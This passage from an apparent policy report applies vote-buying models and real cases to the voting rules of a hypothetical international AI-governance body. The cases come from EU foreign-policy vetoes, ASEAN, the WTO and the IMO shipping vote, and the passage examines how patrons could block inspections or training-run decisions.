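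Suppose a patron wants to force a decision through the 20-member body, and a rival would spend up to $70 million to stop it. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the members have almost no opinion of their own and will refuse unless paid. If the patron buys only the 14 votes it needs, the rival has to win back just one and can offer its whole $70 million to whichever member is cheapest. The patron must therefore promise all 14 members $70 million each, or $980 million in total. If it buys 15 votes, the rival has to win back two and can offer them only $35 million each, so the patron's total falls to $525 million. If it buys all 20, the rival has to win back seven and can offer them only $10 million each. The patron then pays $200 million, about a fifth of the cost of buying 14 votes.

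*Sequential Legislative Lobbying under Political Certainty* (Le Breton and Zaporozhets, 2008) calculates how much more money the first buyer of votes needs than its rival under a given voting rule. If each member has one vote and no strong views, the first buyer needs the rival's budget multiplied by the total number of members and divided by the number the rival has to win. In a body of 20 members with a threshold of 14, the first buyer needs 20/7, or about 2.9 times, the rival's budget to force a decision, and 20/14, or about 1.4 times, to block one. Under unanimity, it needs 20 times the rival's budget to force a decision and an equal budget to block one. A patron defending the status quo under unanimity can therefore hold out against a rival who is nearly 20 times richer and buys first.

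Members usually have views, and the patron has to compensate those who dislike the decision before their votes help it. Each extra vote then costs more, so the patron may stop short of buying every member. *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures* (Banks, 2000) corrected one of Groseclose and Snyder's conditions for when a bare majority is enough, but the correction doesn't affect the basic reason for buying extra votes.

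The assumption about taking turns is more doubtful. Groseclose and Snyder defended it by arguing that a proposal has to beat the status quo, whose defenders can wait to see the first buyer's offers. The economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman objected that the second buyer could approach the same members at the same time. Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, tested both versions. Their subjects played the two buyers and competed for seven votes, which followed a fixed rule. When the buyers took turns, they bought larger majorities than they needed, as the model predicts. The size of those majorities also mostly changed in the predicted direction when the stakes or the members' views changed. The model was less accurate on the exact number and size of the payments, and it did worse when both buyers moved at once, though many of its predictions still held.

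In an AI body, defenders of the status quo would probably have their last chance in the hours before the vote, as in the phone call about the chip licence. A very lopsided result, such as nineteen votes to one, would be poor evidence that members had voted freely. It might reflect real agreement, but a patron might also have bought extra votes to keep a rival from overturning the result. *On the buyability of voting bodies* (Morgan and Várdy, 2011) found that adding members makes a body harder to buy when there is one buyer, but can make it easier when several compete.

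### Offers that cost almost nothing

So far the patron has had to pay every member it captures. Dal Bó (2007), in *Bribing Voters*, showed that a patron can sometimes get the result it wants for almost nothing by promising a large payment only to a member whose vote turns out to be decisive. Dal Bó's 2004 draft gives the example of three neighbours who own green land and don't want to sell it to a developer. Two votes are enough to approve the sale. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for a yes vote, plus full compensation if that vote is decisive. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and the developer gets the sale approved for three pennies.

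The same trick can stop an inspection. Suppose every government in the 20-member body values the inspection at $40 million, and 14 votes are needed to order it. The patron promises eight of them $1 million each for refusing, and a further $40 million to any government whose refusal proves decisive. Each of the eight has to consider what the others might do:

- If fewer than six others refuse, the inspection goes ahead whatever this government does, so it may as well take the $1 million.
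- If seven or more others refuse, the inspection fails whatever it does, and again it may as well take the money.
- If exactly six others refuse, its own refusal stops the inspection. It loses something worth $40 million but receives $41 million.

Each government is better off refusing in every case, so all eight refuse. Blocking takes only seven refusals, so none of the eight is decisive. The patron therefore owes just $8 million, even though those eight governments alone value the inspection at $320 million. The $1 million could be much smaller, since it only has to make refusing slightly better than agreeing.

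Dal Bó found that unanimity defeats this scheme, but it does so only when the patron wants to force a decision through. Every yes vote is then decisive, so the patron has to compensate all 20 members in full. A patron that wants to block a decision can still use the scheme, and needs to approach only two governments. It makes both the same promise, and both vote no. Neither vote is decisive, because the other would have blocked the decision alone. The patron pays $2 million, less than the full price of a single member.

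The scheme depends on assumptions that may fail in an international body. The patron has to see how everybody voted, and the members have to believe that it would pay $41 million if it had to. A patron with a long record of keeping such promises would be more convincing than a new one. An ambassador might find these terms hard to convey through hints and would be unlikely to put them in writing. If the patron can offer only a fixed sum for each refusal, the cost in Dal Bó's model goes back to full compensation for seven governments, or $280 million. The same happens if the patron can see the result but not the individual votes, which is one argument for secret ballots.

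The basic model also assumes that members care only about the result. But a government whose voters would punish it for opposing an inspection loses something even when its vote doesn't change the result. If that loss is $5 million, the patron must pay each of the eight slightly more than that, or about $40 million in all. This is more than before, but still far less than buying seven votes outright. Members could raise the price further by making binding promises to punish any member that gives in to the patron. A competing patron can also end almost costless capture, although Dal Bó notes that capture may survive if entering the contest costs the competitor something.

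A body that ruled out offers tied to decisive votes would still not be safe. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) studies a patron who can only pay a fixed sum for each vote, and members who don't know how strongly the others object. In its simplest case, there are three members and a proposal needs two votes. In dollar terms, suppose each member would lose between nothing and $27 million if the proposal passed, with every amount equally likely. Each member knows only its own loss. If the patron pays two members, both votes are decisive, so it has to offer each $27 million to be certain of success, or $54 million in total. If it pays all three, each member thinks its own vote is less likely to matter and will accept less. Slightly over $8 million each is then enough, or about $24 million in total.

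Louis-Sidois and Musolff proved that the cheapest way to guarantee a result is to pay at least about one and a half times as many members as the rule requires, or all of them if the body is too small for that. In the 20-member body, this means paying all 20 to force a decision that needs 14 votes, and at least ten to block one where seven refusals are enough. They assumed that members would settle on the voting pattern worst for the buyer, so the saving from paying extra members doesn't depend on members being unlucky or confused. Like Groseclose and Snyder, they conclude that a buyer will want more votes than it needs, even though their buyer has no rival.

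### What happens when the body reaches no decision

The default outcome also has a large effect on the price, because it determines whether a patron has to block a decision or force one through. At the prices in the table and with a threshold of 14, a patron that wants a training run to go ahead would pay $140 million to block a restriction but $525 million to force a permit through. Under unanimity, blocking would cost $5 million and forcing $1,050 million. Requiring permission therefore raises this patron's costs far more than any change of threshold that the members are likely to agree on.

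Requiring permission for training runs also shifts the cheap veto to a rival company's home government, which can stop a safe run for $140 million, or for $5 million under unanimity. The body might then spend years refusing permits for commercial reasons that its members present as safety concerns. Governments can be expected to argue for the voting rules that suit them. A state that hosts a frontier developer has good reason to support unanimity for restrictions and simple majorities for permits. A state that fears being left behind, or fears the technology itself, has reason to argue the reverse.

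One body can use different defaults for different activities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes defaults based on the size of a training run. It would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. If the members could not agree, small runs would go ahead, runs in the middle band would not start, and the ban on the largest runs would stay in place. A patron that wanted one of the largest runs to proceed would therefore have to get the members to lift the ban.

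A default can weaken even if its text doesn't change. The draft agreement acknowledges that better algorithms and data make models trained with a given amount of computation more capable over time. A run of 10²¹ FLOP, which needs no approval, might eventually produce a model that the members would have wanted to examine. Lowering the threshold would take a new decision, which a patron could block, so deadlock can come to favour developers even under strict rules. One remedy would be to lower the threshold automatically each year unless the members vote to keep it. A patron of the developers would then have to win a vote to stop the rules from tightening.

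Buchanan and Tullock also compared every voting rule with leaving people free to act on their own, and argued that a sufficiently demanding rule could make collective control not worth having. They had in mind matters such as fire hazards and mosquito-breeding pools, where a delay of a few months is usually tolerable, but a training run might finish in that time. If companies are free to train by default, a patron may not need seven votes against a restriction. It may only need to persuade one or two members to ask for another technical report, if that delays the vote until the run is over. If the run had to pause while the members deliberated, the same delay would work against the company.

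## Unanimity and consensus: EU foreign policy, ASEAN and the WTO

Under unanimity, a patron that wants to block a decision needs the support of only one member government. The European Union has used this rule in foreign policy for decades, and journalists cover its members' quarrels closely, so it has the fullest record of how the veto works.

### How the EU's veto works

Under Article 31 of the Treaty on European Union, member governments decide foreign and security policy unanimously unless the treaty makes an exception. The unanimity rule also covers sanctions and the statements the EU makes in its own name at the UN. A few decisions, such as those that carry out an earlier unanimous decision, need only a qualified majority. Even then, a government can prevent the vote by citing "vital and stated reasons of national policy".

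Governments use the veto less than the rule allows. Ovádek, in *Tracking EU Member States' Vetoes*, counted 46 reported vetoes by 15 members since June 2011, on tax and enlargement as well as foreign policy. Heinz (2026) updated the total to 48 in March, 21 of them Hungarian. That is about three vetoes a year, while the Council, where the governments' ministers meet, adopts well over a hundred foreign-policy decisions in a typical year. A lone veto is conspicuous, and a government that casts one will soon need the others' help with something else. The law scholars Goldmann and Alemanno, in Verfassungsblog's *Towards Qualified Majority Voting in EU Foreign Policy* (2026), write that states wanting to work constructively "have to pick their fights".

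But Ovádek's list probably understates how often governments obstruct decisions. It leaves out refusals that the press never heard about and subjects that stay off the agenda because everybody expects a veto. A government that opposes a measure can also keep quiet if it knows another will block it. So if a patron had captured two members, the second might never appear on the list.

### Greece, China and the port of Piraeus

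In June 2017 Greece blocked an EU statement criticising China's human rights record at the UN Human Rights Council. It was the first time the EU had failed to make its statement there, according to rights groups quoted in Business Recorder's *Greece blocks EU statement on China human rights at UN* (2017). A Greek official called the text "unconstructive criticism of China". The human rights organisation Dui Hua pointed out that the Chinese shipping company COSCO owned a controlling stake in Piraeus, Greece's largest port. COSCO had bought the stake in 2016, while Greece was selling state assets under the terms of its bailout.

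The case for capture rests on this dependence and on China's reaction. Greece was still in a debt crisis and had few other investors on that scale. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman expressed appreciation to "the relevant EU country for upholding the correct position" (Reuters, *China commends Greece's blocking of EU statement on China human rights*, 2017). The statement wasn't binding, so Greece lost little by blocking it except its partners' goodwill. One EU diplomat called the veto "dishonourable" (The Guardian, *Greece blocks EU's criticism at UN of China's human rights record*, 2017).

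Other facts fit this explanation less well. COSCO had already paid for its stake and couldn't move the port, so China's leverage would have come mostly from investment it hadn't yet made. FIDH's *Blocking of EU Human rights diplomacy in favour of authoritarian countries* (2017) reports that Greece also blocked criticism of Egypt, and attributes this to Greek commerce with both countries. A Greek spokesman, quoted in humanrightsdefenders.blog's *Greece prevents EU criticism of human rights in China* (2017), said instead that criticism should be more constructive "when the stability of a country is at stake". That argument suits Egypt, whose government had fallen twice since 2011, much better than China. The EU also delivered a statement at the council's next session, in September, while COSCO still owned the port.

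Chinese investment probably made the Greek government more willing to object, but no offer or threat has come to light. The government, led by the left-wing party Syriza, also had its own reasons to resent the European creditors who were asking for its support. The case is therefore weaker evidence of capture than its frequent retelling suggests.

### Hungary's many vetoes

Hungary blocked an EU statement on Hong Kong in 2021. *A foreign policy of vetoes* (2021), published by the China-CEE Institute, which the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences set up in Budapest, discusses this veto and two others by Hungary from that period. Hungary had two possible patrons at the time. It was seeking Chinese money, including for a railway from Budapest to Belgrade, and it bought most of its oil and gas from Russia.

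Neither explains the whole pattern. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary's Orban Is Gone. Now the EU Unanimity Rule Should Go Too* (2026) lists the governments of Egypt, Georgia, Israel and China among those that gained from Hungary's blocks. Hungary depended very little on Egypt or Georgia. Its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, seems to have disliked EU criticism of other governments' domestic conduct in general, perhaps because his own government received a lot of it. In *Prime Minister Viktor Orbán on common European foreign policy*, from the Embassy of Hungary in Washington, he defends one veto as a treaty right. He also argues from ideology and voters, saying that western European governments have millions of Muslim citizens to consider and central European ones don't.

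Hungary also used its veto to get money from the EU. Ovádek (2025) describes how the other members bought off Hungarian threats, for example by releasing funds they would otherwise have withheld over rule-of-law violations. Hungary was acting more like Buchanan and Tullock's holdout, who demands a larger share from the group, than like a captured member. But a government that sells its vote to its partners may also consider outside offers, and Ovádek notes that accommodating Hungary often meant accommodating Russia or China too.

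Governments present every veto as a defence of sovereignty, and the EU has no formal test to distinguish this from leverage over an unrelated matter (Euronews, 2026). In 2020, for example, Cyprus vetoed sanctions on Belarus, with which it had no quarrel, to put pressure on the EU over a dispute with Turkey (Centre for European Reform).

### The €90 billion loan to Ukraine

EU leaders first hoped to finance Ukraine with a loan backed by frozen Russian assets, most of which are in Belgium. Belgium feared the legal and financial consequences and wouldn't agree unless the others shared the risk without limit. On 18 December 2025 the leaders agreed instead to borrow €90 billion on the markets. Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia promised not to block the deal in return for bearing none of the cost. Gros argued in *The European Council That Quietly Ended the Era of the National Veto* that the deal decisively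 weakened the veto.

The agreement held for two months. Most of the package needed only a qualified majority, but the EU's seven-year budget had to guarantee the loan, and amending that budget required unanimity (Peters, Przetacznik and Maes, 2026, *EU support for Ukraine for 2026-2027*). In late January a Russian strike on a pumping station stopped the flow of Russian oil through Ukraine to Hungary and Slovakia. Orbán accused Ukraine of dragging out the repairs, which Ukraine denied. On 23 February Hungary and Slovakia blocked the budget amendment they had earlier accepted and held up a new round of sanctions on Russia. Thu Nguyen of the Jacques Delors Centre, a research institute, thought it was the first time a member had vetoed something after agreeing not to (Kiorri, 2026, *Passerelles, Article 7, coffee breaks*).

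Orbán lost the Hungarian election on 12 April by a landslide. Ten days later the Hungarian oil company MOL and the Slovak government confirmed that Ukraine had resumed the transit, and EU ambassadors approved the loan the same day. On 23 April every delegation voted for the budget amendment, according to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 2140/26* (2026).

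The timing suggests that oil mattered. Orbán's outgoing government lifted the veto when the oil returned, not as soon as the campaign ended, and Slovakia joined the block even though it had no election that spring. Domestic politics also mattered. *Oil for a loan* (2026), an analysis from the Polish state research centre OSW, describes how Orbán's party used the stoppage as one of its main tools to mobilise voters against Ukraine. OSW also doubts it was an accident that Ukraine restarted the pipeline just after the election. Holding out had become pointless for Ukraine, because it risked running out of money by June and Orbán's successor, Péter Magyar, wanted the oil too.

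Russia gained from the delay, but there is no sign that it had to ask for it. Hungary used its veto to get something from Ukraine, which controlled the pipeline. Dependence on Russian oil gave Hungary its own reason to do what suited Russia, much as Hirschman would have expected. A test for capture that covers only orders or payments from a patron would miss such a case.

The veto also worked, since oil deliveries resumed before the loan was paid out. Kiorri reports that Patrick Müller, a professor of European studies in Vienna, warned before the settlement that such concessions "create incentives to do it in the future as well".

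### The letter of the eleven

Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania, Spain and Sweden asked for an end to "obstructive" vetoes in a letter to Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, in September 2026. Liboreiro (2026), in *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy*, lists its five principles. Governments should:

- cooperate sincerely and show solidarity with each other;
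- abstain constructively, by stepping aside from a decision without stopping it, where they would now veto;
- keep foreign-policy decisions separate from "substantially unrelated" matters;
- explore ways to move from unanimity to a qualified majority within the existing treaties;
- give "substantiated vital reasons" if they want to block such a move.

The third principle is aimed at open bargaining like Hungary's over the pipeline. It would do less against capture, because a captured government has a strong incentive to hide the link between its vote and its supplier. Requiring governments to give substantiated reasons might help a little more, since the other members could check them, although Greece easily found a reason in 2017.

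The fourth principle refers mainly to the passerelle, a treaty clause that lets EU leaders switch foreign-policy decisions to a qualified majority without rewriting the treaties. They could switch one type of decision at a time, though never for military matters. But the switch itself requires unanimity, so a patron that benefits from the veto needs only one government to block the switch. According to Kiorri, no government had used any of the EU's passerelle clauses between their introduction in 2009 and April 2026.

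In April, Bruegel's *Europe beyond unanimity on security* (2026) urged leaders to use the clause at once, before another government copied Orbán's methods. Using it wouldn't have saved the Ukraine loan, because the foreign-policy clause doesn't cover the budget. Goldmann and Alemanno argue that even after the clause is used, governments could probably still stop a vote by citing vital national reasons. Duval (2026) writes in *The European treaties offer untapped opportunities to overcome deadlocks* that most governments have declined to use even the majority votes the treaty already allows, partly because they fear losing their own veto later. Germany signed the letter but has itself blocked EU sanctions on Israeli politicians and restrictions on trade with Israeli settlements.

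A more modest reform would require several states to block a decision together. The European Liberal Forum (2026) proposes a minimum of 15% of the members, representing at least 5% of the EU's population, which in practice means five states. In the 20-member AI body, 15% would be three members. At the prices used earlier, the cost of blocking would rise from $5 million to $30 million, which would still be cheap for a patron trying to protect a training run.

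Small states have traditionally seen the veto as protection against large ones, and none of the three Baltic states signed the letter. A few days later, Malta's foreign minister, Chris Fearne, argued that the EU could act faster by preparing common positions earlier, and that its positions carry more authority when "every Member State can recognise itself" in them, according to *Malta defends consensus decision-making as Europe’s best response* (2026), from the Maltese foreign ministry. At the same meeting, Fearne called for restrictions on trade with Israeli settlements, the measure that Germany had been blocking. Goldmann and Alemanno think this is the usual pattern, in which large members can hold out on issues that are sensitive for them, while small ones are pressed to accept the large members' position unless, like Orbán's Hungary, they have stopped caring about their standing.

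Nuttall (2026), in *11 EU members push to curb foreign policy vetoes*, notes that some governments tried to get round the German objection in June and July by treating the restrictions as trade policy, where a qualified majority can be enough. Such rules give governments a reason to fight over how a measure is classified. An AI body that required unanimity for "security" decisions and a majority for "technical" ones could face the same fight over whether an inspection was technical.

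### Cambodia and the South China Sea

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is even more committed to agreement, and its charter makes consultation and consensus the basis of its decisions. In July 2012 the foreign ministers of its ten members met in Phnom Penh, with Cambodia as chair. The Philippines wanted their joint statement to mention its recent standoff with Chinese ships at Scarborough Shoal, and Vietnam wanted a reference to its offshore economic zone, where China had just invited bids for oil exploration. Cambodia rejected several compromise wordings offered by other ministers, and the meeting ended without a joint statement for the first time in ASEAN's 45 years.

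Cambodia relied heavily on China for investment, loans and aid. China's president, Hu Jintao, had visited Phnom Penh that spring, just before an ASEAN summit there. In September, after the veto, China promised Cambodia more than $500 million in loans and grants, and a Cambodian official said the Chinese premier had thanked Cambodia for its role as ASEAN chair. The sum was far larger than anything Cambodia could have gained from the wording of a statement.

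Cambodia said ASEAN shouldn't take sides in disputes between individual states. It may have believed this, but a year earlier it had taken its own border dispute with Thailand to the UN Security Council and welcomed ASEAN's involvement. Cambodia had no claim in the disputed waters and, unlike Hungary in 2026, no election campaign built around the issue. Dependence therefore explains this veto better than it explains the Greek one, though there is no proof of an explicit bargain.

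Holding the chair made Cambodia's veto more effective, because it controlled the text as well as its own consent. Chen finds that China's agencies promised far more to governments chairing ASEAN or the African Union, which suggests that Beijing understands the value of that position. About a week later, Indonesia's foreign minister persuaded all ten members to accept six general principles on the South China Sea. The principles didn't mention Scarborough Shoal, so a single dependent member had both delayed the agreement and kept the disputed subject out of it.

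### Consensus at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has more than 160 members and almost always decides by consensus. Only members present at a meeting can object, which puts small members with no permanent mission in Geneva at a disadvantage. The WTO's founding agreement allows a majority vote if consensus fails, but governments have avoided voting because each wants to keep its power to object.

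The WTO's founders made an exception for trade disputes. Under the earlier General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a panel's ruling took effect only if every government accepted it, so the losing side could block the judgement against itself. Since 1995, under a rule called reverse consensus, a ruling has taken effect unless every member present agrees to reject it. Rejection almost never happens because the government that won the case would have to agree to it. In the 20-member AI body, an inspection order under reverse consensus would stand unless all 20 governments opposed it, so a patron that had captured 19 of them still could not block it.

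Governments accepted this partly because they could appeal to a standing court, the Appellate Body, whose seven members served four-year terms. Three of them had to hear each case. But appointing members still took ordinary consensus. The United States blocked a second term for one member in 2016 and has refused all new appointments since 2017. By December 2019 only one member was left, too few to hear a case. By 2025 other governments had proposed more than 80 times to fill the vacancies.

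A panel's ruling can't take effect while an appeal is pending, so a losing government can now block it indefinitely by appealing to a court with no judges. Indonesia did this in 2022 after the EU won a case against its restrictions on nickel exports. Losing governments have thus regained the veto that reverse consensus took away, even though the text on rulings hasn't changed. The EU, China and some other members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States and India have not joined.

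The same weakness could appear in an AI body whose inspection orders took effect automatically but whose inspectors needed every member's approval. A patron could block replacements and let the inspectors' terms run out. The body could prevent this by keeping inspectors in post until members agreed on successors, or by appointing them by majority vote. Either rule would have defeated the American tactic at the WTO.

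The United States and India have both blocked WTO decisions for their own reasons, not at the direction of a patron. American administrations of both parties complained that the Appellate Body had exceeded its powers, especially in rulings against US duties on goods sold below their normal value. At the WTO's 2024 conference in Abu Dhabi, India opposed adding an agreement on investment procedures to the organisation's rules. More than 120 members, many of them developing countries, supported the agreement, which would have bound only those that signed it. India argued that investment lay outside the WTO's mandate and that agreements among some members would weaken those among all. It also wanted progress on its own priority of gaining permission for larger public food stocks.

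Greece and Cambodia were small and dependent, but much of the WTO's paralysis comes from members that no outsider could easily buy. A body designed only to resist capture would overlook this problem. Finding every member a second chip supplier, for example, would not stop such members from blocking decisions.

### Pressure on the last holdouts

An outsider can sometimes force a decision through even under these rules, as happened in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members set conditions for exporting nuclear material and technology and decide by consensus. In 2008 the United States asked the 45-member group to exempt India from a rule that allowed most sales only to countries with international inspections at all their nuclear sites. India had tested nuclear weapons and refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

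At a first meeting in August, Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the resistance to the exemption. They wanted conditions, including an automatic end to sales if India tested again. Senior American officials then pressed the reluctant governments in their capitals, and President Bush and his secretary of state also made calls. By the second meeting, in September, the main holdouts were Austria, Ireland and New Zealand. India's foreign minister publicly restated a voluntary halt to testing. On 6 September the group adopted the exemption without the automatic end to sales, and one diplomat told reporters that the decision was followed by silence instead of the usual applause.

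The earlier estimate of $1,050 million to force a unanimous decision assumed that all 20 members objected. In Vienna most members supported the exemption or didn't care enough to fight it, so the United States had to win over only a handful. Each holdout that gave way also left the rest more exposed, because three governments are easier to watch and punish than six, and each would have taken more of the blame for a failure that India and the United States would both have resented.

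It is unclear how far this was capture. In return for their consent, the holdouts got the Indian statement and the text's references to it, and the exemption allowed sales without requiring anyone to make them. They may have decided that this was the best compromise available. But the number and rank of the callers suggest that relations with Washington weighed heavily in their decision. China was in a stronger position when India later sought to join the group. China objected in 2016, and American support for India wasn't enough to overcome the objection.

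### The case for unanimity

Defenders of unanimity claim first that it protects minorities. Their best example is Belgium, which in December 2025 faced a specific loss from the plan for Russia's assets and objected, and the other leaders found a different way to raise the money. But Cambodia's veto defeated the Philippines and Vietnam, the two members with most at stake. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had the same legal right to refuse as China but couldn't hold out as long. The veto seems to protect a government mainly to the extent that it can withstand pressure, so it is least reliable for dependent members, which may want it most.

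The second claim is that governments join a body more readily if they can refuse its decisions. This is plausible, especially for the United States, which has rejected international control of AI outright, but it is hard to test on bodies whose members have already joined. The WTO's founders did accept reverse consensus, which suggests that governments will give up a veto over particular rulings if they expect to bring cases as well as lose them. But an AI body couldn't offer the same balance of gains and losses to the few states that host frontier developers, because most states would never host one.

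Unanimity should also improve compliance, because governments are more likely to carry out what they have agreed to. Hungary's promise on the Ukraine loan is a counterexample. Governments that lost WTO cases while the Appellate Body was working mostly changed the measures at issue, though often slowly, without having consented to the rulings. An AI inspection depends most on the consent of the state where the data centre is located, because its officials have to let the inspectors in. Unanimity also requires the consent of the other 19 members, so a patron seeking a veto has 19 more governments it could try to persuade.

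## Simple and qualified majorities: the EU Council and the shipping organisation

The EU passes most of its laws by a qualified majority, so the other governments can outvote one that objects. According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, a decision needs the votes of at least 55% of the member states (15 of the 27), and those states must have at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against. Three or fewer states cannot block a decision, however large their populations.

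### Who can block a decision in the EU Council

Under these conditions, any 13 states can block a proposal, because only 14 are then left to vote in favour. A smaller group can block it only if it has at least four states and more than 35% of the population. The population shares below are rounded from 2025 figures.

| Group that refuses | States | Share of population | Does it block? |
|---|---|---|---|
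| Germany, France and Italy | 3 | 47% | No, it has fewer than four states |
| Germany, France, Hungary and Malta | 4 | 36% | Yes |
| Germany, Romania, the Netherlands, Belgium, Czechia and Portugal | 6 | 34% | No |
| The same six and Sweden | 7 | 37% | Yes |
| The 12 smallest states | 12 | 8% | No |
| The 13 smallest states | 13 | 10% | Yes |

The five largest states are Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland. The other 22 have about 34% of the population, just too little to block a decision on population alone. A patron therefore needs at least one of the five unless it can win over 13 governments. If Germany is the only large state on its side, it needs at least six smaller ones as well. Under unanimity, Greece alone blocked the statement on China in 2017.

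Forcing a decision through is harder. The 25 states other than Germany and France have about 66% of the EU's population, so a patron that couldn't win over either country would need nearly all the others.

Poptcheva and Devaney (2014) note that the threshold rises to 72% of states if the proposal doesn't come from the European Commission, the EU's executive. That is now 20 states, so eight can block. Governments that can't block a proposal may still be able to delay it. According to EU Monitor's *Council decides by qualified majority vote*, opponents with 55% of the states or population needed to block can ask for a postponement while the Council looks for a solution. Germany and Hungary together meet the population threshold, which is about 19% of the EU total.

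In 2023 a group of experts appointed by the French and German governments suggested setting both thresholds at 60%, partly to reassure smaller states. A decision would then need 17 states, and a block would need either 11 states or more than 40% of the population. Germany and the six partners in the table would need two more medium-sized states to block a decision. But a patron that sought only small states' votes would need 11 of them instead of 13, and the 11 smallest have about 7% of the population. If small states' votes are as cheap as the evidence on aid suggests, the change would make blocking cheaper for a patron with money but no large states as allies.

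### The vote on Chinese electric cars

On 4 October 2024 EU governments voted on extra duties of up to 35.3% on electric cars made in China, after the Commission had found that Chinese state aid to the industry was unfair. Ten voted for, five against and 12 abstained. Cleary Trade Watch's *Definitive duties adopted by the EU on Chinese battery electric vehicles* (2024) lists the opponents as Germany, Hungary, Malta, Slovakia and Slovenia. France, Italy and Poland voted in favour, while Spain and Sweden abstained.

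The duties on Chinese electric vehicles had the support of ten states with about 46% of the EU's population, far short of an ordinary qualified majority. But PISM's *In Landmark Decision, EU to Impose Definitive Tariffs on Chinese EVs* (2024) notes that the EU uses a reverse qualified majority for such duties, so the Commission's proposal stands unless a qualified majority opposes it. Blocking it would have required votes against from 15 states with 65% of the population, according to Geggus (2024), in *Definitive tariffs on BEVs made in China approved in EU vote*. The five opponents had about 23%. Since the governments had neither approved nor rejected the proposal, the Commission could go ahead.

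If China had persuaded all 12 abstaining governments to vote against the duties, the opponents would have had more than enough states (17) but too little of the population (about 54%) to block them. Because a majority of states would have been opposed, the Commission would have had to consult governments and take the proposal to an appeal committee, where the same reverse rule applies. To stop the duties there, China would also have needed the votes of France or Italy, or of Poland and a medium-sized state such as the Netherlands.

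China had tried to change votes before October. It opened inquiries into European brandy, which comes mostly from France, and into pork, a major Spanish export to China. Spain had supported the duties in a non-binding vote in July. Its prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, visited China in September and called on the EU to reconsider, and Spain abstained in October. France faced similar pressure and voted for the duties anyway. Spain's change of position looks more like capture than any other in this vote, although Sánchez may also have concluded that a trade war was a bad idea.

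Germany's opposition is harder to classify. PISM describes heavy lobbying against the duties by China and the German car industry, whose position Chancellor Olaf Scholz shared. German carmakers sold a large share of their cars in China and feared retaliation, so the government had its own economic reasons for opposing the duties. A population condition relies on large states being hard to capture, and Germany's ties to the Chinese market make that less certain.

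China continued to retaliate after the vote. On 8 October it announced temporary measures against EU brandy and hinted at action on pork and large-engined cars, as Trivium China's *EU says "Yes" to tariffs on Chinese EVs* (2024) reports. Two days later its commerce ministry told Chinese carmakers to pause large investments, such as factories, in countries that had backed the duties, according to two people quoted in Business Day's *China tells carmakers to halt investment in EU countries backing EV tariffs* (2024). CSIS's *Slamming the Brakes* adds that China made no official statement about this instruction. The instruction came too late to affect this vote, but governments would remember it at the next one. The EU hadn't published the individual votes, as Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade's *EU to hit Chinese EVs with additional tariffs* points out, but this barely protected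 the ten supporters because reporters learned from diplomats how countries had voted.

Abstaining was the safest choice for a government that feared both China and its European partners, and twelve governments abstained. Their abstentions would have helped block the measure under the ordinary rule, but the reverse rule treated them as consent.

The same rule would make an AI inspection harder to stop. In the 20-member body, an inspection would go ahead unless 14 members voted against it, whereas seven refusals would otherwise be enough to stop it. At the prices used earlier, a patron's cost of blocking an inspection would rise from $140 million to $525 million. But the rule would also give much more power to whoever controls the proposals. A patron that had captured the chief inspector could send inspectors into a rival's laboratory if it could keep seven governments from voting against the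 inspection.

### The solar-panel dispute of 2013

In 2013 the European Commission planned duties averaging about 47% on Chinese solar panels. China responded with an inquiry into European wine, which threatened France, Italy and Spain far more than Germany. France and Italy supported the duties, while Germany led the opposition. At least 15 of the 27 governments reportedly opposed the plan. Many had honest reasons, since cheap panels helped their installers and their climate targets.

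In June the Commission imposed temporary duties, which it could do without the governments' approval. The rate was 11.8% for two months and was then due to rise to about 47.6%. Permanent duties had to go to the Council by December, and under the rules of the time a simple majority of governments could reject them. The opponents already seemed to have that majority. In July the Commission accepted a settlement in which Chinese producers promised a minimum price and a limit on the quantity they sold.

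In both disputes, opponents had to gather enough votes to block the duties, but in 2013 they needed only a simple majority of states, with no population condition. Once Croatia joined that July, this meant 15 of the 28 members. The EU moved to the higher threshold in 2014. Under the old rule, 14 of the 27 members could have defeated the car duties in 2024, so China would have needed to persuade only nine of the 12 abstaining governments to vote against them. The 2013 settlement may still have resulted more from real disagreement than from the rule, because a Commission opposed by most governments has political reasons to compromise even when it can legally go ahead.

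### The shipping vote of October 2025

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, faced a patron that could influence many more of its members. In April 2025 its environment committee approved the draft Net-Zero Framework, which would set a fuel standard for ships and charge them for emissions above a limit. gCaptain's *IMO Delays Adoption of Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year* gives the vote as 63 to 16. The committee was due to formally adopt the framework at a special session in October.

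The United States had opposed the framework openly. In August, three cabinet members warned that it would "not hesitate to retaliate" against the framework's supporters, according to Friedman, Bearak and Smialek in *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*. A week before the expected vote, a second statement threatened visa restrictions, port fees and other penalties. Nine diplomats described more pointed threats in private. American officials told an Asian ambassador that his country's sailors would lose the right to go ashore at American ports, and warned Caribbean diplomats that they could be barred from the United States. The officials used their harshest language with small or poor countries that depend on the American economy.

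European negotiators reported similar treatment. *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules* (Mathiesen, Gavin and colleagues, 2025) quotes one official as saying that colleagues were summoned to the US embassy in London and threatened with the loss of relatives' visas. The US government denied making personal threats but acknowledged derailing the deal. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said he had personally spoken to officials in about 20 countries.

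On 17 October the committee voted to adjourn for a year, after Singapore proposed a delay and Saudi Arabia called for a vote. S&P Global reports 57 votes for the delay, 49 against and 21 abstentions, with 54 needed. The motion would have failed if four of its 57 supporters had voted against it.

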